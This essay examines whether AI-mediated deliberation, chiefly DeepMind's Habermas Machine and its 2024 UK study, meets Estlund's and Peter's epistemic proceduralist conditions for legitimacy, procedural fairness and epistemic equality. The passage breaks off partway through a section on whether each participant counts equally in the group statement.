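# Does AI-mediated deliberation preserve procedural fairness and epistemic equality?

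## How does a language model mediate a group's deliberation?

In AI-mediated deliberation, a language model summarises views, drafts shared statements or carries messages between participants in a group discussion. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training, it can summarise, answer or draft on request. People deliberate when they exchange views and reasons about a common question before settling it. Juries do this, as do citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss a public issue. A mediator is a third party who helps them work towards a result without taking sides.

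*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the best-known system of this kind, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, on people in the United Kingdom. Participants write their opinions on a political question. The system drafts a group statement, meant to express what they can jointly endorse, and they vote on it and criticise it. The researchers named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

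Suppose a town council adopted such a statement as its housing policy. Legitimacy here means the policy's moral standing to bind residents, including those who dislike it, which is different from whether they accept it. Many people would judge legitimacy by how the text was produced. Procedural fairness concerns whether each resident had the same power to shape the text, and epistemic equality concerns whether the procedure treated each of them as someone with knowledge and judgment of their own. Human drafters have always raised both worries, since whoever writes up a meeting has some influence over what it is taken to have agreed. Here the drafter is software that no participant chose and whose workings few of them could inspect. The question is whether participants remain equals who judge for themselves when a machine drafts the group's text.

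Designers turn to AI because of what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A democratic process should count everyone equally, include as many people as possible and have them think the issue through, but a process that achieves two of these aims tends to fail at the third. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give an example of each failure. A mass vote is equal and inclusive but doesn't require anyone to deliberate. An online forum is open to all and full of argument, but organised interests and unequal access skew it. Structured exercises such as Stanford's Deliberative Polls give participants an equal voice and time to think, but are hard to extend to large groups. Deliberation can also be very slow. Public consultation on how the United States should allocate donor kidneys took 20 years to produce a new algorithm,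 which doctors and patient groups praised. An AI mediator that can process any number of written opinions and answer within seconds looks like a way to achieve all three aims.

### From counting votes to drafting text

Before language models, designers enabled large groups to deliberate by limiting what participants could do. The leading example is Polis, open-source software that dates from 2012. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyses 119 Polis consultations and describes how one runs. The convener, the body that organises the consultation, supplies a first set of short stand-alone statements. Participants see them one at a time and answer agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anyone else's. The software puts the votes in a large table, reduces it to the main dimensions of disagreement, and groups people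 who voted alike. Participants and the convener then see where the groups agree and disagree.

Taiwan used Polis in a consultation on how to regulate Uber, and a German political movement, Aufstehen, drew 33,547 participants with it in 2018. Remesh, a similar platform, goes further by using collaborative filtering, the technique behind many online recommendations, to infer responses that participants have not given (*Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, 2023). The same paper describes a general tradeoff of richness for scale, in which many people can take part because each is limited to a few simple actions.

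The results of a Polis consultation depend partly on how it is designed and run. The convener picks the opening statements and decides which new ones to admit, the software can report only two to five groups, and Gelauff found that participants had access to fewer than half of the statements their consultation generated. But nobody writes on the group's behalf. Every statement that people vote on comes from the convener or a participant, and the software only does statistical analysis. Polis on its own therefore falls outside AI-mediated deliberation as defined above.

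The second use, and the first to involve language models, is summarising. A consultation may collect thousands of free-text comments, far more than an official or a participant will read, and a model can condense them into an overview. The team behind Polis has considered using language models for this, as well as for facilitation and moderation. Talk to the City lets a reader ask questions about the collected opinions in conversation. A summary can mislead by what it leaves out or puts first, but a sceptical reader can check whether the original comments contain the points it makes.

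That check is not enough for the third use, drafting, because the model writes a text that no participant submitted, and the text succeeds if the group endorses it. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Polis, which maps a disagreement, with the Habermas Machine, which produces a single statement of consensus. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, describes a sample session from the study's supplementary materials in which a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first draft mainly opposed compulsion and recommended that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, an idea that no participant had brought up. That recommendation would be an error in a summary, but in a draft it may be either what a good mediator should contribute or the mediator's own opinion presented as the group's. Of the three uses, drafting therefore gives the most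 reason to doubt that the result is the participants' own.

### A round with the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine uses caucus mediation, in which each participant communicates privately with the mediator and not with the others. Human mediators have long used such private meetings to prepare a proposal that all sides might accept. In the 2024 study, participants never addressed one another and saw each other's views only in the machine's drafts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues see an advantage in this separation, since people may write more frankly when no one else in the group is watching, but they concede that it gives up much of the trust and empathy that can develop when people talk face to face.

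A round on one question takes about 15 minutes. People and machine alternate as follows.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opinion | Participants | Each writes 10 to 200 words in private, with five minutes to do it |
| 2. Drafting | Machine | A language model writes 16 candidate statements from the opinions |
| 3. Simulated election | Machine | A second model predicts each person's ranking of the 16, and a voting rule picks one winner; steps 2 and 3 repeat until there is a shortlist |
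| 4. First vote | Participants | Each rates and ranks the statements on the shortlist; the same voting rule picks the winner |
| 5. Critique | Participants | Each comments in private on the winning statement |
| 6. Revision | Machine | The system drafts new candidates and holds new simulated elections |
| 7. Second vote | Participants | Each rates and ranks the revised statements |
| 8. Final choice | Participants | Each chooses between the first winner and the revised winner |

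The opinions averaged 65 words, and most gave both a position and a reason for it. Until the critique stage, a participant's written opinion is the only information the machine has about their views.

The system uses two language models. The first, which writes the drafts, is a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The researchers fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples from earlier sessions in which 2,473 people in 578 groups discussed 1,630 questions. Each example paired a group's opinions with a statement that participants had rated highly. According to the LessWrong explainer, the team did this three times, with new participants each time, and kept only statements that averaged above five on a seven-point scale. The model's standard for a good group statement thus comes from the ratings of these earlier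 volunteers, most of whom had signed up through an online research platform.

The second is the personalised reward model, which predicts how each participant would rank the candidate statements. It is much smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters. Its input is the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement, and its output is a single number, the reward $r$, which stands for how much that participant is likely to agree with that statement. The researchers trained it on real rankings, which they broke down into pairs and fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Under that model the probability that a person prefers statement $a$ to statement $b$ is

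$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

so a statement whose reward is one point higher than its rival's should win the comparison about 73 per cent of the time. Sorting the 16 candidates by reward gives a predicted ballot for that participant. The word "personalised" promises more than this delivers. The model has no history or profile of anybody, and two people who typed the same paragraph would receive the same ballot, however differently they might have voted.

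The system then counts the predicted ballots, one per participant and all weighted equally, using the Schulze method. This is a ranked-choice voting rule that organizations such as the Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation have used in their elections. The method first compares every pair of statements by counting how many ballots rank each above the other. A statement that beats all the others in these comparisons wins outright.

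Sometimes no statement does. Take seven people and three statements. Three people rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by five to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three, so that the group's preferences run in a circle. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, breaks the circle by looking at chains of victories. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, and the strength of $a$ against $b$ is that of the strongest chain leading from one to the other:

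$$P[a,b] = \max_{\text{chains from } a \text{ to } b}\ \min_{\text{links in the chain}}\ (\text{strength of the link})$$

In the example, A reaches C through B, and both links have five supporters, while C's direct win over A has only four. A therefore ranks above C and, by the same reasoning, above B, so A wins.

Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule with a property that social choice theorists, who study voting mathematically, call independence of clones. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. A language model that writes 16 drafts from the same handful of opinions is likely to produce many near-duplicates, and the designers did nothing to make the drafts diverse beyond preventing exact repeats. Under a cruder rule, near-duplicates could split the vote. If four people out of seven want the voting age lowered and three do not, a count of first choices favors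 the four when only one draft represents their side. But if their votes are divided evenly between two almost identical drafts, the opposing draft wins by three votes to two and two. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because each of the two drafts still beats the third by four to three.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out limits to this protection in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. It holds only for exact clones. Drafts that are merely similar, so that some people rank a third statement between them, can still affect the outcome unpredictably. The protection also makes the number of drafts of each kind irrelevant. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters treat as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins, even though it was only one of a hundred drafts. Chooi and colleagues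 object more broadly that the Schulze method follows majorities, which affects how much weight a minority has in the final text.

Each simulated election turns 16 drafts into one, and the system runs the whole procedure several times to fill the shortlist. Chooi and colleagues give the shortlist's size as four, which means participants read four of 64 drafts. (The figure of 16 is an adjustable setting; Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention 32 as an example.) Participants therefore vote on a shortlist that the system has already chosen using rankings it predicted for them. If the reward model is wrong about two people in a group of five, a statement that most of the group would have ranked first can drop out, and nobody will know that it existed. When the researchers removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that the simulated election contributed more than any other part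 to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

Participants' own votes give them some protection against bad predictions, since they can rank a poor finalist last. But they cannot recover a good draft that never reached them, and the protocol does not let them submit their own. They also do not see the rankings that the system predicted for them and used as their ballots. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that a future version could display these predictions and let people correct them during the discussion. This would be a considerable change, making the hidden election closer to a first vote that participants could supervise.

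Participants can instead criticise the first winning statement. The machine then drafts again, using their critiques, the original opinions and that statement. The cycle could in principle continue for as many rounds as a group wanted, but the study stopped after one set of critiques. At the end, each participant chooses between the first winner and the revised one. Participants cannot reject both, but they can record their dislike in the ratings.

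The model produces a group statement, and a council that wanted to act on it would still need some further procedure to adopt it. Tessler and colleagues argue that people may endorse a group statement because it fairly reports a "settled disagreement", and they describe common ground as shared information that can inform later proposals.

### The study behind the system

Between January and August 2023, Tessler and colleagues collected data from 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom. Most joined through a crowdsourcing platform for online research, so they were a convenience sample of people who happened to be available, with few over 65. Participants worked through three questions in groups of about five, which took about an hour. They rated their positions on those questions before the first round and after the last so that the study could measure changes of opinion. The researchers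 told them that an algorithm wrote the statements.

A language model also helped set the agenda. The team wrote 175 example questions, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more, and then reviewed these for safety, clarity and their potential to provoke a range of views. They kept about 5,500. Typical questions were whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service. The team deliberately removed questions likely to draw offensive comments, so the system has had little exposure to disputes in which people insult one another.

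Seven experiments evaluated the finished system. The three main ones involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds of deliberation. Three further experiments each changed one element of the procedure. In one, 245 people wrote critiques, and the researchers compared statements from a version of the machine that received the critiques with those from a version that did not. In another, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. The third compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a group member whom the researchers had picked at random, instructed in the task and offered a bonus for statements that the group preferred. That comparison left out the critique stage.

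The seventh experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such assemblies, found a sample of 200 people that matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online in groups for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, including ones about immigration, Brexit, the minimum wage and the size of the prison population. Every group discussed the same questions, so the researchers could see whether views in separate groups moved in the same direction.

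Real citizens' assemblies, such as the one Ireland set up in 2016, spend much of their time hearing experts and establishing facts before members form a view. The virtual assembly skipped that phase and began with opinions. The Habermas Machine also does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They recommend using the system only as one part of a larger process. Their experiments therefore test how well the machine writes statements that people will endorse, given what they already believe.

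Chinchilla dates from 2022 and is several generations old, and it is hard to say how much difference a newer model would make. The researchers' small reward model predicted how people would rank statements better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger system that they had given instructions but no special training. Training on real rankings evidently mattered more than size in that comparison. But Gemini 1.5 Pro is itself old now, and current models may predict better or draft more persuasively. Worries about the hidden shortlist apply to any successor that keeps the same design, because the sequence of steps does not depend on the model inside it, but error rates and writing quality may differ.

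The claim that most needs further evidence concerns scale, which was the reason for using a machine. Five people do not face a trilemma because they can simply talk. Tessler and colleagues argue that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once, but they tested only small groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a system seeking endorsement from very many people might settle on short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily tell whether a text distilled from a thousand opinions rested on views people had actually expressed. They propose dividing a thousand residents into a hundred virtual tables of ten. Each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would then look for common ground among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten results. Residents could inspect the text at every level, which would make the process more transparent,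 but by the last level a resident's own paragraph would have gone through three rounds of drafting by the machine.

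## What do epistemic proceduralists require of a legitimate procedure?

Suppose the town council adopts its housing policy after an open consultation and a proper vote, and one resident remains sure, perhaps rightly, that the policy is unjust. Many people would say that she still has to comply, within limits, and that the council may enforce the policy against her. Epistemic proceduralists try to explain why. They hold that the policy binds her because of the procedure that produced it, and that this procedure needs epistemic merit, meaning merit as a way of finding things out. David Estlund put forward the view under this name in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997). Fabienne Peter, in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008), agreed that knowledge matters to legitimacy but disagreed about how.

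### Why neither good results nor fairness is enough

A simpler theory, which Estlund calls a correctness theory, holds that a policy binds everyone if it is just and nobody if it is unjust, however it was made. The difficulty is that people disagree about what is just. After a close vote, nearly half of the voters may think the new law is unjust, and each of them would have to conclude either that the law does not bind her or that she was mistaken. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century philosopher, expected losing voters to conclude that they had been mistaken, provided the community had conducted the vote properly. Estlund thinks nobody should have to change her mind about justice because she lost a vote.

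Instrumentalists judge a procedure by its overall results rather than law by law. Peter's examples are Richard Arneson and Steven Wall, who start from an ideal of equal distribution. They see no loss of legitimacy in giving some citizens less political power if doing so would bring a society closer to that ideal. Peter objects that reasonable people disagree about which ideal is right, and that respecting them means letting them take part in the choice. She relies on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between people's well-being and their agency, which is their capacity to form and pursue their own goals. She also follows Sen in arguing that people often learn what their needs are by discussing them, so nobody can simply consult the ideal beforehand. She admits that instrumentalists can accommodate this second point by treating discussion as a way to discover the best outcome. The point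 about agency is harder for them to accommodate, although they can still deny that respect requires a share in the decision.

Estlund concludes that fairness alone gives a decision very little moral force. Suppose the council tossed a coin to choose between two housing plans. The procedure would be fair, since no resident would have more influence than any other, yet few would feel bound by the result. Estlund suggests that people want a procedure to take account of their views because they expect those views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

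Giving everyone a hearing might itself be a kind of fairness, one that a coin toss lacks. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends large legislatures on this ground. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) replies that a hearing seems to lose much of its point if a full and equal discussion leaves decisions no better than pulling them from a hat. He also compares debate with darts. The residents could pin the options to a board, throw, and adopt whichever option collected the most darts. Everyone would have an equal chance to use whatever skill they had, as in a debate. If debate is the better way to settle housing policy, the reason is epistemic rather than a matter of fairness, because argument has some connection with good reasons and dart-throwing has none.

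The argument shows convincingly that fairness alone does not make a procedure legitimate. But legitimacy could still require fairness as well as accuracy, and Estlund's own position on this has shifted.

### A modest claim to accuracy

In 1997 Estlund set two conditions for democratic legitimacy. The procedure must be fair, and it must be defensible, in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept, as the best at reaching right answers among procedures that do better than random.

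Estlund's model is the jury trial. If a jury acquits someone, the neighbours have a duty not to punish that person themselves, and if it convicts, the jailer has a duty not to open the cell. These duties hold even when the jury is wrong. But if the court had drawn lots, it is hard to see why neighbours or jailers should obey the result. A verdict therefore has moral force partly because trials, with their evidence, cross-examination and joint discussion, tend to reach the truth. Estlund thinks democratic laws have moral force in the same way.

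"Better than random" has an exact meaning in *Democratic Authority*. Justice requires some laws, forbids others and permits the rest. A good procedure should tend to pass the laws that justice requires and should tend not to pass the ones it forbids. It is better than random if it meets both of these conditions and beats equality in at least one:

$$\Pr(\text{pass } x \mid x \text{ is required}) \ \ge\ \Pr(\text{pass } x)$$

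$$\Pr(x \text{ is permitted} \mid \text{pass } x) \ \ge\ \Pr(x \text{ is permitted})$$

Estlund deliberately sets a modest epistemic standard, requiring a procedure to do better than random selection. Suppose justice forbids 40 of 100 proposed laws and permits the other 60, 10 of which it also requires. A legislature that picked 20 of the 100 by lot would on average pass 2 of the required laws (20 per cent), and 12 of its 20 laws would be permissible (60 per cent). A legislature that passes 5 of the required laws (50 per cent), and 15 permissible laws out of 20 (75 per cent), does better on both counts. Yet it has still passed five unjust laws and failed to pass five that justice required. A correctness theory would need a procedure that is nearly always right, since each mistaken law would lack legitimacy, whereas Estlund's theory can extend legitimacy to most of the mistakes.

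Estlund attributes this accuracy to ordinary discussion under good conditions, not to the jury theorem, a mathematical result about majorities that he thinks does not fit real politics. In 1997 he listed seven such conditions, none of which involves picking out anyone as especially wise. Every adult may take part. Participants sincerely address questions of justice rather than the advantage of their own group, and they share a conception of what justice is. They judge an argument fairly, whoever makes it and however many people support it. Each person's views are easily available to the others, at least through someone else who holds them. The participants have had varied lives, and they are healthy, safe and educated enough to have time and energy for politics.

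Estlund offers the list as an example of what might be enough, without trying to prove that it is. He also leaves aside the growing number of experiments on group discussion, many of which have discouraging results. Until someone measures how often real discussions beat a lottery, his theory gives a council no reason for confidence.

Estlund tests his theory on a scheme he calls Queen for a Day, in which a lottery picks one citizen to decide each issue. The scheme is fair, and if most citizens decide better than random, so does the lottery. A single bad monarch could do great damage, but a rare expert would also get a turn, and Estlund thinks these effects roughly cancel out. His only possible objection is therefore that voting might be more accurate. If it were not, he would accept the lottery as a proper way to make law.

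Epistemic proceduralists must also explain why a tolerably accurate procedure should create a duty to obey. Estlund separates the state's moral permission to enforce a law from the citizen's duty to comply with it, since "legitimacy" often covers both. He bases the duty on what he calls normative consent. Suppose someone who has done a great deal for you asks you to spend an afternoon clearing out a garage under her direction, and it would be wrong to refuse. Estlund thinks that wrongly refusing would not free you from her authority, and you would have the same duty as if you had agreed. He then argues that it would be wrong to refuse consent to a democratic system that meets his conditions, because a society badly needs some acceptable way to pursue justice. This is perhaps the most contestable step in the theory. Estlund grants that if you wrongly refuse to lend your car, nobody may take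 it, and a critic could argue that if you wrongly refuse to consent to a government, you likewise have no duty to obey it.

The duty to obey has limits. A majority cannot take the vote from a minority and expect obedience, because that would destroy the procedure that gives the law its force. No procedure, however good, could make it legitimate to punish people by boiling them in oil.

### Obeying without agreeing

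The resident who lost the vote must comply with the council's policy, but on Estlund's account she need not agree with it. She can believe that the council followed the procedure properly and that the policy binds her, while still thinking the policy is wrong. A correctness theorist cannot allow this combination of beliefs. If the policy binds her only because it is right, she must believe it is right before she can see any reason to obey.

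Estlund suspects that people are entitled to keep their moral opinions even against overwhelming odds. In his example, you draw a card from a deck of 1,000, each bearing a moral statement on which you have no firm view, and you know that 999 of the statements are true. Your card says that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. The statement is almost certainly true, but Estlund doubts that you now have a good reason to believe it, since the odds don't make it seem right to you. Few people would take this attitude to physics, where it would usually be irresponsible to trust your own impression over a physicist's word.

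Estlund later found the card example puzzling, and in *Democratic Authority* he concedes that it is probably not sensible to say that a statement is certainly true but that you don't believe it. His view of the losing voter does not depend on the example, because a procedure that is only somewhat better than random gives her at most weak evidence that the outcome is correct, and her duty to comply does not rest on that evidence.

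### Why experts have no right to rule

Estlund argues that the importance of accuracy does not justify rule by the people who know most, which he calls "epistocracy." He breaks the argument for epistocracy into three claims: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than others which these are, and those people should therefore rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two claims. Estlund grants both but denies that the third follows, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to anyone's rule.

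Estlund uses a "qualified acceptability requirement" to explain why knowledge gives no right to rule. Nobody may use force on others to uphold a law unless there is a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. "Qualified" means roughly "reasonable". Someone who rejects equal votes because he thinks his own race should rule cannot defeat a justification, however sincere he is. But a view can be mistaken and still qualified. Even if the pope knew God's will, Estlund says, it would not follow that a government could coerce atheists on the strength of Catholic doctrine.

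Some critics call the requirement too exclusive, since it disregards certain people's objections. Estlund replies that the alternative is to give Nazis a veto over every justification. Others call it too inclusive, since it respects objections that are false. He answers that the truth about justification may itself be that power must be acceptable to people who are reasonably mistaken. The requirement is hypothetical, so nobody has to vote on whether a justification is acceptable. A justification can fail because of a reasonable objection that nobody has raised, and it can succeed despite loud protest from people whose objections don't count.

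Rule by experts fails the requirement because it depends on what Estlund calls an invidious comparison, a claim that certain citizens are wiser than the rest. The hardest case for him is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give university graduates extra votes. Estlund accepts that a good education improves political judgment, but graduates may also share features that make their judgment worse, such as the biases of one class or race. A defender could correct for this by giving the extra votes to a sample of graduates that matched the population in race, class and gender. A doubter could reply that the sample might still contain more than its share of people with prejudices that no survey can detect, or might be skewed in a way nobody has thought of. Given the history of some people ruling others, Estlund thinks this suspicion is neither crazy nor malicious, and he sees no other ground for disqualifying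 it.

Someone could raise this sort of suspicion about almost anything, including equal votes. Estlund answers that an unequal franchise places some people permanently under others, and that this extra relation of rule needs its own justification. If that justification fails, equal votes remain the default. The reply is a good one, but the argument depends heavily on which views count as "qualified", a term he never fully defines. He says openly that he will draw the line between qualified and disqualified views as the argument requires. A reader who thought the doubter's last suspicion unreasonable could accept the whole framework and still side with Mill. Applying the requirement to a real procedure therefore means arguing about which objections are reasonable, and the theory gives few rules for doing so.

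### Legitimacy without a right answer

Peter keeps the idea that deliberation produces knowledge but drops the assumption that a correct decision exists beforehand for the procedure to find. She borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between imperfect and pure procedures. A criminal trial is imperfect because there is a fact about who is guilty and the trial can miss it. A procedure is pure when there is no independent standard for its result, which counts as good simply because the procedure produced it. Estlund's theory, like a trial, assumes an independent standard that the procedure can fail to meet. In Peter's theory, which she calls pure epistemic proceduralism, a decision is legitimate if it results from deliberation under politically and epistemically fair conditions.

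Political fairness covers people's equal opportunity to take part, though Peter does not commit herself to exact criteria for it. Epistemic fairness concerns how a group handles claims to knowledge, and it applies from the moment people start gathering facts, well before they argue over proposals. For its content she turns to Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, who set out four norms for scientific communities:

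- The community has publicly recognised venues for criticism, and it does not push critics to the margins.
- Criticism has uptake. People who make a claim and people who criticise it respond to each other, and their views can change as a result.
- Members judge claims by public standards, so that both sides know what they are arguing about. The standards are themselves open to criticism.
- Members have tempered equality of intellectual authority. Nobody gains credibility from wealth, rank or political power, though differences in knowledge may still count.

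A council that published a study of housing demand but gave residents no way to challenge it would breach the first norm, and one that collected their objections but ignored them would breach the second. Longino's reason for these norms is that the assumptions behind an inquiry are usually tacit. If every planner owns a car, a plan may assume that every household does, and the planners are unlikely to notice until someone without a car objects. On this account, criticism tests a claim and is also part of what makes it knowledge.

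This leads to Peter's main complaint about Estlund, which is that if there is a correct answer and the majority tends to find it, people who still disagree after the vote look mistaken. Peter thinks continued dissent can be productive, because it may show that a group has misunderstood its own problem. She shares this thought with Elizabeth Anderson, who found it in the American philosopher John Dewey. But Dewey valued inquiry for solving common problems, and Peter points out that people with different values may not agree on what counts as a solution.

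Peter also thinks that the coin toss proves less than Estlund supposes. Besides selecting between two plans, deliberation shapes what people want and influences which plans reach the agenda. A coin toss does neither, so someone who cares only about procedure still has a reason to prefer discussion. Peter accepts a weaker form of the objection, since theorists of pure fairness rarely explain what people learn from one another. She then raises it against Estlund, who uses accuracy to choose among democratic procedures but, in her view, says too little about the learning within them.

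Estlund's own writings contain most of a reply. He argues against an earlier group of theorists who praised deliberation for recognising good reasons but made no claim about its results. If the procedure picks out better reasons, something outside the procedure must make them better, so these theorists are relying on an independent standard after all. If it doesn't improve decisions at all, it has little value. He compares it with letting a school committee plan its own prom so that the students come to appreciate the arguments on each side, which is worthwhile but hardly a basis for making laws. He also finds it odd to honour citizens' debates about justice while denying that there is anything for them to be right or wrong about. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, defends the protection of dissent as a crucial part of public life because it gives the public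 a chance to discover and correct its errors.

Estlund and Peter are therefore closer on dissent than Peter's criticism suggests, since both want procedures that keep objections under consideration. Estlund thinks dissent is useful because it leads towards better answers, so he would see no loss in a procedure that reached equally good answers without it. Peter thinks such a procedure would lack part of what makes a decision legitimate. Estlund's dilemma is a serious challenge to Peter's position, because it raises the question of why Longino's norms are good if not for the quality of their results. Peter would answer that the norms describe how people treat one another as knowers, and that this matters in itself.

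### What people who disagree owe each other

Peter (2012), in *The Procedural Epistemic Value of Deliberation*, gives an argument for that answer. It concerns epistemic peers, people you consider as likely as yourself to make a mistake about the matter being discussed. Peers don't need equal qualifications or intelligence, so they can include citizens discussing a question too broad for anyone to be an expert on.

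Suppose two residents have read the same reports on the housing plan. One is 80 per cent confident that it will lower rents and the other is 20 per cent confident. They explain their reasons, neither finds a mistake in the other's reasoning, and they still disagree. Some philosophers hold that each may keep their original level of confidence, provided each has responded sensibly to the reports. Others, whom Peter finds more persuasive, hold that each should move at least some way towards the other's level. On the strictest version of this view, both would move to 50 per cent. If one had checked the figures twice and the other had been in a hurry, the careful one could move less, or in a clear enough case not at all.

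The reports have not changed, so your reason to revise your view comes from knowing that you are fallible and that someone you regard as your equal disagrees with you. Peter's accountability thesis holds that in some disagreements, people have reason to answer to each other's claims and to consider revising their own. She draws on a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Darwall takes from Thomas Hobbes. You follow counsel because of what someone points out to you, but you obey a command because of who gives it. If you are stepping on someone's foot, for example, she has standing of her own to demand that you move. Darwall thought that only moral reasons could work like this and that reasons for belief are always a kind of counsel. Peter argues that disagreement between peers is partly an exception, because your peer has standing to make claims on what you believe.

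The epistemic value of deliberation is only partly procedural, because both people deliberating are still trying to find out what is true. Peter concedes that this value is "never purely procedural" and that accuracy remains the only thing valuable in itself about a belief. She still holds that the legitimacy of a decision is purely procedural. But her concession bears on her dispute with Estlund, because anyone who wants to show that deliberation produces knowledge now has to refer to a truth outside the deliberation, much as he said.

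Some philosophers offer a rival explanation of the thesis, treating a peer's disagreement as one more piece of evidence to weigh along with the reports. Their advice would often be similar, but the reason to answer would be what the disagreement indicates about the facts, and the relation between the two people would matter less. Peter's reading is plausible for people who face one another and can explain themselves, and her conditions for accountability reflect this. People must treat their peers as equals, without giving extra weight to a belief because it is their own. They must also be willing to enter the discussion and explain what they believe, and must respond to both the evidence and the claim that others present.

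This is compatible with Estlund's refusal to require losing voters to change their minds. Peter asks people to reconsider their views after an exchange with an equal who must also reconsider, whereas Rousseau asked only the minority to give way, and to a result rather than to an equal.

The political philosophers Enrico Biale and Federica Liveriero propose a position that draws on both authors. Like Estlund, they think legitimacy depends on equal inclusion and epistemic quality. But they think the epistemic quality lies in citizens who disagree giving each other reasons, so they don't use an independent standard for outcomes. They object that Estlund does too little to recognise citizens as people who reflect on political questions for themselves.

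### Five tests

Estlund's and Peter's conditions for legitimacy can be turned into five tests for any procedure by which a group reaches a common position, including one in which a language model drafts the text. Neither philosopher was writing about machines or offering a checklist, and they support the five tests to different degrees.

| Test | What it requires | Support from Estlund | Support from Peter |
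|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | Each participant's view has the same power to shape the outcome | Strong in 1997, weak by 2008 | Strong |
| Equal hearing | The procedure understands and credits each participant as a source of knowledge on the same terms | Moderate | Strong |
| Own judgment | Participants form and keep their views without deferring to an authority they have not accepted | Strong | Moderate |
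| Mutual accountability | Participants respond to one another's claims and owe one another reasons | Weak | Strong |
| Qualified acceptability | Every qualified point of view could accept the justification for the procedure | Strong | Moderate |

Estlund and Peter disagree most sharply about whether a legitimate procedure must give people an equal say. In 1997 Estlund required a fair procedure that was impartial among individuals' opinions. In *Democratic Authority* he dropped the word "fair" from the corresponding sentence, and Peter noted at the time that the new version demands less political equality. Equal votes remain the default, but Estlund says in a note that he is not arguing for equal voting power, only against one kind of argument for unequal power. He imagines a society that lets farmers vote in only some elections so that they have time for the harvest. His case against rule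 by experts does not exclude this arrangement, because nobody is claiming that farmers are less wise. By 2009 he was writing that various inequalities are bound to pass his test, although the system as a whole would have to remain recognisably democratic. Peter holds that political fairness is part of legitimacy itself and that better results cannot make up for its absence.

Equal hearing follows directly from Longino's norm of tempered equality and from Peter's demand that peers recognise each other as peers. Estlund's support for it is more conditional. One of his seven conditions is that arguments be judged without regard to who makes them, but he lists this as something that helps a group reach good decisions. If a procedure could ignore some people's arguments and still reach equally good decisions, he would need a different reason to object to it.

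The positions are reversed on the test of own judgment, which is central to Estlund. He says that reasonable citizens should not surrender their moral judgment on important matters to any person or procedure, however wise or reliable. Peter praises this feature of his theory, and her respect for agency supports it, but she also thinks that people sometimes have to yield a little to their peers. A participant can therefore change her mind and still pass this test, but she fails it if she changes her mind only because an authority she has not accepted produced a different answer.

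The requirement of mutual accountability comes mainly from Peter. Estlund wants people's views to be available to one another and thinks that reasoning together improves decisions, but he allows a view to reach the others through somebody else who holds it. He doesn't require that a person who raises an objection get an answer from the people she addressed.

Qualified acceptability is Estlund's own requirement. Peter agrees that a legitimate procedure must respect reasonable disagreement, but she would secure that respect by letting people take part, whereas Estlund asks whether they could accept a justification. He applies the test to the use of force, so it matters most when a council turns a group statement into policy and enforces it. Because the test concerns what reasonable people could accept, high ratings from participants cannot show that a procedure passes.

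Estlund and Peter can therefore judge the same AI mediator differently. Suppose a mediator gives somewhat more weight to the residents a policy will affect most, and its statements are more just as a result. Estlund's later theory could allow this if the justification did not rely on claims about who is wiser and was acceptable to every qualified point of view. Peter would first ask whether the unequal weights were politically fair. If they were not, the quality of the statements could not make the procedure legitimate. Suppose instead that a mediator weighs everyone equally and produces good statements, but gives residents no way to answer one another. Estlund would have little objection as long as the mediator was accurate and acceptable, but Peter would think it left out much of what makes deliberation legitimate.

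## Does every participant count equally in the group statement?

Tessler and colleagues call the Habermas Machine fair partly because every participant's vote has the same weight in its simulated election. The votes do have equal weight, but participants have an equal say only if each person's view has the same power to shape the outcome. An equal vote gives little power to someone who finds none of the drafts acceptable, or whose ranking the system predicted wrongly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept this, and they discuss fairness separately for generating the drafts, predicting the rankings and combining them.

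### The drafts on the ballot

Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two oppose it. If all 16 drafts favour lowering it, the two opponents can only influence which draft wins. The Habermas Machine allows this because its designers ruled out only exact repeats. Tessler, Evans and colleagues now think the drafts should ideally reflect the spread of opinion in the group, with some leaning further towards each side so that the reward model has real alternatives to rank.

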